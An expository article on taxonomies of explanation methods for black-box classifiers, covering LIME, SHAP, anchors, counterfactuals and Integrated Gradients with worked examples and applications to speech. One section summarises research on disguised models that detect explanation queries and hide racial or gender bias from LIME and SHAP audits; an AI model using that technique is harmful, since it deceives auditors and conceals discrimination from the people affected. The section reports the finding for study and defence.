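# Taxonomies of explanation methods for black-box models, and how they apply to speech

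## Black-box classifiers and the distinctions used to sort explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining why a model produces its outputs. It began in the 1980s and revived when deep neural networks and other models that people can't interpret came into use in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. The field now produces hundreds of papers a year. Most overviews sort explanation methods by three distinctions: whether the explanation is built into the model or produced afterwards, whether it covers one prediction or the whole model, and whether producing it requires access to the model's internals. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven such overviews and found little else common to all of them.

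### What makes a classifier a black box

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a score for each of K classes, f(x) = (s₁, …, s_K). The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a bank's model, x might hold an applicant's income, age and debts, and the classes might be "grant" and "refuse". In a voice assistant, x is a recording, and the classes are the commands the device can carry out. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until the scores fit a set of labelled examples.

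In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a polemic against explaining models after the fact, Rudin (2018) separates two reasons why such a function can be opaque. One is secrecy, as with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula, which takes more than 130 factors, is a trade secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the model if its owner released it.

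The other reason is complexity. A deep network can be opaque even when all its weights are public. A reader could calculate a score by hand through millions of simple steps, such as multiplications and additions, and still not know why the input got that score. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, put the limit at human short-term memory, which a model with millions of weights far exceeds. By that measure, even a decision tree, the standard example of a readable model, becomes a black box if it is large enough.

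Publishing a secret model does not make it less complex, but it lets outsiders see which variables the model uses and what form its function takes. Rudin notes that outsiders may not even be able to run test cases on a secret model.

### Stage, scope and applicability

Stage concerns where the explanation comes from. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) defines ante-hoc explainability as using the same model to predict and to explain. Its example is linear regression, whose weights show what each feature contributes. A simpler example is a model that Rudin compares with COMPAS, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida arrest data. The entire model is a list of three rules that a reader can apply by hand. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior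 offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. Sokol and Flach refer to a second model instead, which is a little too narrow because some post-hoc methods differentiate the original model without building another. The term "separate procedure" covers both kinds and comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for models that analyze tissue slides.

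Scope is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines this formally. Let T be a model proposed as an explanation of the black-box model f, let L(T, f, A) be its error in imitating f over a region A of possible inputs, and let Ω(T) be its complexity. T explains f on A if both L(T, f, A) and Ω(T) are low. Global and local explanations differ only in the choice of A. For a global explanation, A is the whole region on which people intend to use f. For a local explanation of the prediction at one input x₀, A is the set of inputs x whose distance d(x, x₀) from x₀ is at most r.

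This best fits surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate the black box. Many methods instead return a feature attribution, which is a score for each feature of one input. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out that such a list contains nothing that can be evaluated at a different input. For those methods, "local" means only that the explanation concerns one prediction.

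*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) illustrates the difference with loans. For one applicant, income alone may explain the decision, because the model would very likely make the same decision for anyone else with that income, whatever their age. To cover all applicants, the example needs two features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Together they divide applicants into groups, such as those with high income and low debt, and everyone in a group gets the same decision.

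Cohort explanations fall between local and global ones. They cover a subgroup of the data or part of the input space, such as first-time borrowers under 25. Researchers mostly build them by clustering the explanations of individual cases, but *ReasonX* (2026) lets the user state the group directly as a constraint, such as age ≥ 20. In the notation above, a cohort is a region A of intermediate size. Since r can take any value, scope looks more like a matter of degree than a choice between two categories, and *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (2024) proposes a continuous measure of it.

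Applicability concerns which models a method works on. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that can be queried. A model-specific method uses gradients, activations or some other structure that only certain models have. Sokol and Flach add a category between these, "model class-specific", for methods that suit a whole family such as linear or logical models, and they reserve "model-specific" for methods that work on a single kind. The procedure in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) belongs in the middle category because it extracts rules only from collections of decision trees. Hatherley and colleagues call saliency maps model-specific even though these work on the very large family of models with usable gradients. This looser usage, in which "model-specific" also covers the middle category, is the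 common one.

Model-agnostic methods work on any model, but they can take a long time to run on complex ones, as Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) warn in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. These methods also use a sample of inputs, so the explanation varies somewhat with the sample.

Crossing scope with applicability gives a grid for post-hoc methods:

| | Local (one prediction) | Global (the whole model) |
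|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | LIME, which fits a simple surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of one input | Partial dependence plot, which traces the average prediction as one feature runs through its values |
| Model-specific | Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients and activations to mark the image regions behind one class score | TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept inside the network's activations |

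LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, Grad-CAM for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, and TCAV for testing with concept activation vectors. A standard example of TCAV measures how sensitive the score for "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to illustrate concept-based explanations in general.

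All four cells contain at least one method, so a method's place on one axis does not determine its place on the other. Methods in the same row can work similarly but differ in scope. LIME and the partial dependence plot both send altered inputs to a model and record the outputs. LIME keeps its alterations near one applicant and weights them by closeness, whereas the partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value for everybody in the data and averages the outputs. Grad-CAM and TCAV both take gradients with respect to a layer inside a network, but Grad-CAM draws a map for one image, and TCAV counts over all the images of a class. The tree-ensemble procedure can produce rules of either scope from the same trained model.

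Stage and scope are also independent. Rudin describes a credit model made of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". The whole model would fill pages, but a refused client needs to see only the ground that applied, which is a true and complete reason for the refusal. So an ante-hoc model can give good local explanations even if it is too long for anyone to understand globally.

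Innani and colleagues go further and call all three axes independent, which is slightly too strong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, notes that the agnostic/specific distinction does not usually apply to ante-hoc methods, because a method that makes one model transparent is tied to that model from the start. Speith therefore classifies only post-hoc methods by applicability. Some combinations of categories are also more common than others. Innani and colleagues found that most methods in the pathology literature were post-hoc, model-specific and local.

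### Why explain afterwards at all

The usual justification for post-hoc methods is that readable models do not always predict as well as opaque ones. The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic statement of this claim in 2001, when he wrote that simple and interpretable functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". Two decades later, Speith reported it as the standard view.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. Her claim concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, where she finds little difference in performance between deep networks or random forests and much simpler models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models exposed errors in the data and false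 assumptions about how they were generated, and correcting those brought significant improvements. The three CORELS rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for a black box plus an explanation, a readable model did equally well.

Her later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), explains why this should happen. Breiman had noticed that datasets often admit many different models with nearly the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Outcomes such as rearrest or default are noisy, in that two people with identical records can end up differently. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, so analysts turn to simpler families of functions, in which a larger share of the candidates perform about equally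 well. If the good models form a large region in the space of all functions, that region contains whole balls of functions around its complicated members. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so a ball of decent size will usually contain a simple function. A large set of good models is therefore likely to include at least one simple model.

The argument depends on that approximation step and on a broad definition of "simple". Rudin grants that plain linear models and the decision trees of 1984 often lose accuracy, and thinks Breiman had only those in mind. The simple models she proposes are optimised trees and generalised additive models, which learn one curve per feature and add the curves together.

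Selbæk and Hammer measured the loss by comparing the two kinds of model on 13 real tabular datasets. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. The black boxes averaged 0.917 and an additive spline model 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer then built predictors from post-hoc explanations alone, by adding up the effect that each explanation assigns to each feature. The best of these used attributions from a method named SHAP and reached 0.895. They reply to Rudin that one can keep the black box's accuracy and give up little of what the readable model would have shown.

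The reply is fair and modest. A gap of 0.017 will matter in some applications and be smaller than the noise in others. The black-box figure is an average over four models, so the best of the four on a given dataset may do better. On the other hand, an optimised tree can represent interactions between features, which the spline model cannot. Selbæk and Hammer themselves say that the result leans against Rudin without settling the matter, since a score does not measure rights of audit and appeal.

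Results from other comparisons are mixed, and the differences tend to be small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles narrowly beat decision trees and rule lists. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic comparison of additive models as strong evidence against the trade-off.

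Interpretable models may instead require more work and computing time. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that an interpretable model can match an opaque one only if someone builds a good deal of subject knowledge into it, which takes specialist effort. In their benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, Billa and colleagues found that methods that search explicitly for sparse models take significantly longer to train. Rudin does not dispute the effort, but replies that in a high-stakes decision an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

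Rudin's own reasoning leads to a different conclusion for speech. Her argument concerns data with noisy outcomes and meaningful columns, but a recording is a long row of air-pressure values that mean nothing individually, and the word a speaker said is usually not a matter of chance. Rudin names image and speech recognition as fields in which the choice of algorithm affects performance, and her 2025 essay accepts that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, lists conditions under which greater complexity can improve accuracy: the true function is complex, the data cover the range of possible values widely, and there are enough data to fit a complex model. Large speech corpora come close to meeting these conditions. Rudin does hold out some hope for interpretable models in such fields, because image networks that classify by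 comparing parts of a picture with learned prototypes lose almost no accuracy. Still, most speech models now in use will have to be explained after training.

This does not answer Rudin's other objection, that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which.

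This argument is hard to answer when a surrogate is presented as a replica of the model, but it has less force against an explanation that claims less. A partial dependence curve correctly describes an average, and it misleads only a reader who takes it for a complete description of the model. Rudin partly concedes this when she suggests renaming many explanations "summaries of predictions". *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar case for local explanations as sources of testable hypotheses about a model. Hatherley and colleagues add that we rely on human experts whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgement, and that approximate explanations can help in measurable ways. In one experiment they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system showed a saliency map along with its prediction.

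### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

A result like the radiologists' shows that an explanation was useful, but not whether it was true. People tend to confuse three different properties here.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually does. In an example from Rudin, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and never uses race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so someone could fit a surrogate whose rule is that the person will be arrested because they are black. The surrogate might reproduce the model's predictions fairly well, but it would still be wrong about how the model computes them. Matching outputs is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but not proof.

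Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people, whether or not it is true. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which explanation methods produced reassuring pictures for untrained networks, which had learned nothing for the pictures to explain. Expertise may not protect people from being misled by plausible explanations. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report research in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched their existing beliefs.

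Reliability is the degree to which a method gives the same answer when repeated under similar conditions. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained the same speech classifier nine times, changing only the random seed. The nine versions agreed on nearly every recording, but their attributions for the same recording mostly overlapped poorly. Shen and colleagues assume that versions which agree so closely rely on the same parts of the signal. If they are wrong, some of the disagreement between attributions comes from differences between the models rather than from the attribution methods. The Rashomon effect is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

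None of the three properties guarantees another. A method that returned the same heatmap for every input would be perfectly reliable and worthless.

### Who wants which scope

Someone refused a loan by a bank wants a local explanation, which shows what counted against their application and perhaps what to change before the next one. An explanation of how the model treats borrowers in general is of little use to them. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability in language processing, assigns local explanations to customers for this reason, and also to physicians, who treat one patient at a time.

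A developer needs a local explanation to investigate a single bizarre output, and a global one to decide which component of the model to improve.

A regulator mostly needs global explanations, because whether a lender treats one group worse than another can only be established from the pattern of its decisions, not from a single refusal. But the rules that regulators enforce often entitle individuals to explanations too. Ramachandram and colleagues point to fair-lending law, which requires banks to justify their credit decisions, and to the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to a clear explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect them. The regulator therefore also has to make sure that applicants can get local explanations.

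These people also have different access to the model. The developer has the weights and can use any method in the grid. The applicant has one input and one output. An outside auditor may only be able to submit more inputs and see the outputs, which rules out the grid's bottom row.

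## Local explanations from inputs and outputs alone

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the scores can still learn a good deal about one prediction by deliberately changing the input, which is called perturbation, and recording how the score changes. Perturbation methods differ mainly in which changes they make and how they turn the resulting scores into an explanation.

To compare these methods, suppose a spam filter scores messages by two words, A and B. A message with neither word scores 0.1, one with A alone 0.5, one with B alone 0.1, and one with both 0.9. B does nothing by itself but adds 0.4 when A is present, which statisticians call an interaction. The message to explain contains both words, so it scores 0.8 more than a message with neither. The problem is how to divide that 0.8 between the two words.

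Let N be the set of all features, and let the value function v(S) be the score when only the features in S are present. Here v(∅) = 0.1, v({A}) = 0.5, v({B}) = 0.1 and v({A, B}) = 0.9.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, leaves the others alone and records the drop in the score:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind attribution methods, credits the idea to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across an image and recorded how a network's score changed at each position.

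In the example, A gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and B gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. These add up to 1.2, although the score only rose by 0.8. Removing either word also removes their interaction, so occlusion counts the interaction twice. Redundant features cause the opposite error. If either word alone were enough for a score of 0.9, removing only one would not change the score, and both would get zero.

### LIME

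LIME replaces the single removals with many random ones and fits a simple model to the results. The procedure, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels). A mask z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts are present.
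2. Draw N random masks and build the altered input z that belongs to each.
3. Query the model for the score f(z) of every altered input.
4. Give each altered input a weight πₓ(z) that falls with its distance D from the original x.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted scores, with at most K non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

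Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the N samples, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K features and zero otherwise. Because this hard limit makes the exact problem intractable, LIME first picks K features with the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

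If all four masks in the spam example are weighted equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, with an intercept of zero. It therefore predicts 0.8 for the message, whereas the filter returned 0.9. LIME does not force the surrogate to match the model, even at the input it explains.

The method can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Its accuracy didn't reveal that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", but LIME did. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

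The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of superpixels will explain why, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a model, the players are features and the payoff is the change in the score. Let the features enter one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change it causes on entering. If A enters first, it adds 0.4 and B then adds another 0.4. If B enters first, it adds nothing and A then adds 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, which sum to exactly 0.8. For d features the formula is

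φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Occlusion uses only one term of this sum, the one in which i enters last.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. Missingness means an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its attribution cannot fall. The theorem takes the value function as given, so it does not settle which value function to use.

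The same paper introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a regression much like LIME's. It drops the penalty Ω and replaces the closeness weights with

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of features present and C(d, k) the number of masks with k features. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. In the spam example this fixes the intercept at 0.1 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.8, and the best fit to the two remaining masks is again 0.6 and 0.2. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature, or drops one, weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. LIME, by contrast, gives its highest weights only to masks that keep nearly everything. If the regression covers all 2ᵈ masks it returns the exact Shapley values, and in practice people run it on a sample.

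### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

Anchors and counterfactual explanations explain a decision rather than a score, so they need a cut-off. If the filter blocks any message that scores above 0.6, it blocks this one because both words are present. If the cut-off were 0.4, A alone would be enough.

An anchor is a rule that states such a sufficient condition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it through two quantities. For a rule R and random altered inputs z near x,

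precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x) given that R holds for z ), coverage(R) = P( R holds for z )

The method searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is very probably at least τ, usually 0.95. It starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps several promising candidates and uses its queries on those hardest to tell apart. For a sentiment model and the sentence "This movie is not bad", it found that any similar sentence containing both "not" and "bad" would almost certainly get a positive label.

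Unlike a list of weights, a rule makes clear where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw explanations and then predicted what a model would do on new cases, or answered "I don't know". After one explanation of an income classifier, students shown an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, and those shown a LIME explanation in 68%. But the anchor group made predictions in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group, so the LIME group made more correct predictions overall, as well as many more wrong ones. After a second explanation of the same classifier, precision was about equal (87% for anchors and 90% for LIME). The anchors' advantage was clearer on two visual question-answering tests.

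Anchors do badly near a decision boundary, where the rules become so long that they show little except that the case was close. The income model gave one applicant a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, although the data had only twelve attributes.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Carrillo and colleagues describe it as the smallest such change, found by choosing x′ to minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where d is now a distance and f returns the predicted class. With the cut-off at 0.6, deleting either word unblocks the message, so there are two equally small counterfactuals. With the cut-off at 0.4, the only one is deleting A. Bodria and colleagues give the example of a film review whose label turns from positive to negative when "not that bad" is changed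 to "that bad".

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) connects these explanations to European data protection law and discusses three uses for them: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a different one next time. The last use depends heavily on how the search measures distance. A numerically small change, such as becoming five years younger, may be impossible for the applicant. In images, the smallest change that flips the label is often an adversarial perturbation, a scatter of pixel changes too faint to see, which doesn't help people understand the decision.

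### What the queries cost

In this table d is the number of features.

| Method | What comes out | Model queries for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A score for each feature | d + 1 |
| LIME | Up to K weights | N, set by the user |
| Exact Shapley values | A score for each feature | 2ᵈ, times the number of reference inputs |
| KernelSHAP | An estimate of the same scores | The number of sampled masks, times the number of reference inputs |
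| Anchors | A rule with its precision and coverage | As many as the search needs, usually thousands |
| Counterfactual | An altered input with a different label | As many as the search needs |

Exact Shapley values for 20 features take about a million queries, even with a single reference input (an example that supplies values for absent features). Sarpong and Commey regard exact Shapley values as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. A counterfactual search that tries every option also grows quickly. With ten features and five alternative values for each, there are 50 ways to change one feature, 1,125 ways to change two and 15,000 ways to change three.

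The time this takes depends almost entirely on the model. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes for an image-classification network. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that Anchors took an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on income data and 513 seconds for the language model Llama 3 (8B) on film reviews. The paper's faster version stores half-finished rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to new inputs. It cut the 513 seconds to 59, but its rules were longer (5.4 conditions on average instead of 4.3) and covered slightly fewer cases.

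### Choices hidden in the methods

Few models accept an input with missing features, so each absent feature must be replaced with something, called the baseline. LIME paints absent superpixels grey. The 2018 version of Anchors superimposes a different picture on them, and in text it swaps absent words for similar words with the same part of speech. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes Anchors as replacing absent words with an unknown-word placeholder, so two people who run Anchors on the same sentence may send quite different inputs to the model. The paper also points out that LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately.

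The choice of baseline can determine the attribution. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, applied to the input (1, 1). The two features share the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the baseline is (1, 0), because only that feature has changed. Both attributions are valid, and differences of this kind account for much of the disagreement among attribution methods.

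The width σ matters whenever features interact. Suppose LIME samples all four masks of the spam example equally often and measures the Euclidean distance between them. With a very wide neighbourhood, the weights for A and B are 0.6 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values. At σ = 1 they are about 0.69 and 0.29. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach the occlusion values, 0.8 and 0.4. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports more generally that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights distribute non-linear effects among features quite differently.

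LIME's default neighbourhood is also not very local. With the default σ of 0.75√d, an altered input with every feature removed gets a weight of 0.17 by the formula above, compared with 1 for the original.

A less visible choice is whether to draw the absent features independently of the present ones. The marginal value function takes them from other examples without regard to the features that remain:

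v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function takes them only from examples that agree with x on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ]

The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent, but features in real data rarely are. Suppose that half of all real messages contain both A and B and the other half contain neither. The average score is then 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to divide between the two words. The marginal version gives 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B, while the conditional version gives 0.2 to each because the presence of either word guarantees the other.

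If the filter instead ignores B and returns 0.9 whenever A is present and 0.1 otherwise, B's marginal Shapley value is 0, but its conditional Shapley value is still 0.2. The marginal calculation, however, relies on the filter's scores for messages that contain one word without the other, and no such messages exist.

Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for nearly all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Others prefer the conditional version because it avoids impossible inputs, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) develops more accurate approximations for data with dependent features. The marginal version seems better for learning what a model uses, and the conditional one for learning what a feature indicates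 about the likely output. The name SHAP covers both. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectations, then assume independent features to make the calculation practical, and the usual software uses this simplified calculation.

### Different samples, different answers

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors all use random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. In the spam example, suppose a run of LIME draws only three of the four masks. If it misses the message with neither word, A gets a weight of 0.8 and B gets 0.4. If it misses the message with only A, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0. If it misses the message with only B, each word gets 0.4.

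Four masks are few enough to try them all, but an image with 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵ masks, and 5,000 samples miss nearly all of them. The weights depend on which masks are sampled because the two words interact. If their effects simply added, any three masks would give the same weights. LIME's limit of K features makes the variation more visible, because when two features have almost equal weights, which one is listed can change from run to run.

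LIME gives distant samples less weight, which Ribeiro and colleagues say makes it "fairly robust to sampling noise". This weighting helps if the model is nearly linear close to x, but it also leaves fewer samples that count, which can make the explanation noisier. How much the explanations vary between runs depends on the model and the number of samples, so a user has to repeat the run to find out.

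Halving the random error takes about four times as many samples. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same answer every time, but that answer is no closer to the one a very large sample would give. Anchors keeps sampling until it can estimate a rule's precision with enough confidence, which requires more queries. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution report the number of samples, the seeds and an estimate of the variance.

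### Unrealistic queries and disguised models

Removing features at random produces inputs that nobody would submit, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. Training doesn't prepare a model for such inputs, yet the explanation relies on its scores for them. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their altered pictures are bizarre. An image network still detected a beagle with over 90% confidence when the dog had no legs or was underwater. This is true of the network, but it may have little to do with how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

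Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone could exploit this. They first found that real defendants' records in the COMPAS data were easy to tell apart from the altered copies that LIME makes of them. They then built models that decided purely by race or gender on real records but behaved harmlessly on altered ones. The table gives the share of test cases in which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation. In these tests, the disguised model used a single harmless feature on the altered records.

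| Data | Sensitive feature | Hidden in LIME | Hidden in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP. On real test records, the decisions of the models built to deceive LIME exactly matched those of the openly biased originals. Those built to deceive SHAP agreed with the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases, so they had lost some of the bias they were meant to hide. SHAP was also harder to deceive when the disguise used two harmless features instead of one. The sensitive feature then dropped from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread credit over several features when no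 single one accounts for the score. Changing LIME's neighbourhood width made no difference.

The obvious fix is to query the model only on realistic inputs. One way is to estimate how features depend on each other and sample the absent ones conditional on those present. Another is to train a generative model to fill the gaps. MAPLE avoids artificial inputs by fitting its local linear model to real training examples, which an ensemble of decision trees selects for relevance. All of these methods need data that an outside auditor may not have. Sarpong and Commey point out that conditional distributions are hard to estimate when there are many features, and that a generative model must also be validated.

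Conditional sampling can also mislead an audit for discrimination. Because it credits features for what they reveal about each other, a model that uses only race may appear to rely partly on postcode, and vice versa. An auditor who has real records can avoid this problem by comparing decisions across groups directly. The disguised COMPAS models would have failed this check because their predictions on real defendants still followed race.

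## Local explanations that use the model's internals

A developer who holds a network's weights can avoid most of the queries that an outside auditor needs. When the network runs forward on an input, its internal units produce values called activations. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then works backwards from one class score to compute the gradient, the score's exact derivatives with respect to every input value. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas occluding a 100 × 100 image one pixel at a time takes 10,001 forward passes. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that pixel-by-pixel occlusion can take several hours per image on a large network.

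### Gradients and saturation

The simplest attribution is the derivative itself:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when feature i changes slightly. For an image, a picture of these values is called a saliency map. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). Many people multiply the gradient by the input, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, this is the amount each term adds to the score.

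A derivative can mislead because it describes the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, although the score is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. This problem, called saturation, can also occur when the function is not perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

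Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, because they can change erratically between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. The maps look cleaner, but if the model's output is flat around the input and the noise is too small to leave that region, the average is still zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, collects gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

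IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i moves. In the saturation example, the line runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the feature moves by 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output.

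The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores for any number of features. Let g(α) be the score at a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's attribution, and integrating the whole sum gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Five points give 0.8 in the example, and 101 points give 0.99. The user knows what the total should be, so they can easily check whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

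The method also revealed faults in models. A model that sorted questions by type treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions even though their neighbours differed, which revealed a flaw in the architecture.

The baseline matters here as much as it does for Shapley values. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model recognised the object by its dark parts. Sarpong and Commey report work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which most features' attributions had opposite signs under an all-zero baseline and an average one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. It needs both properties because an imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant",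 and the attributions might then reflect peculiarities of that picture.

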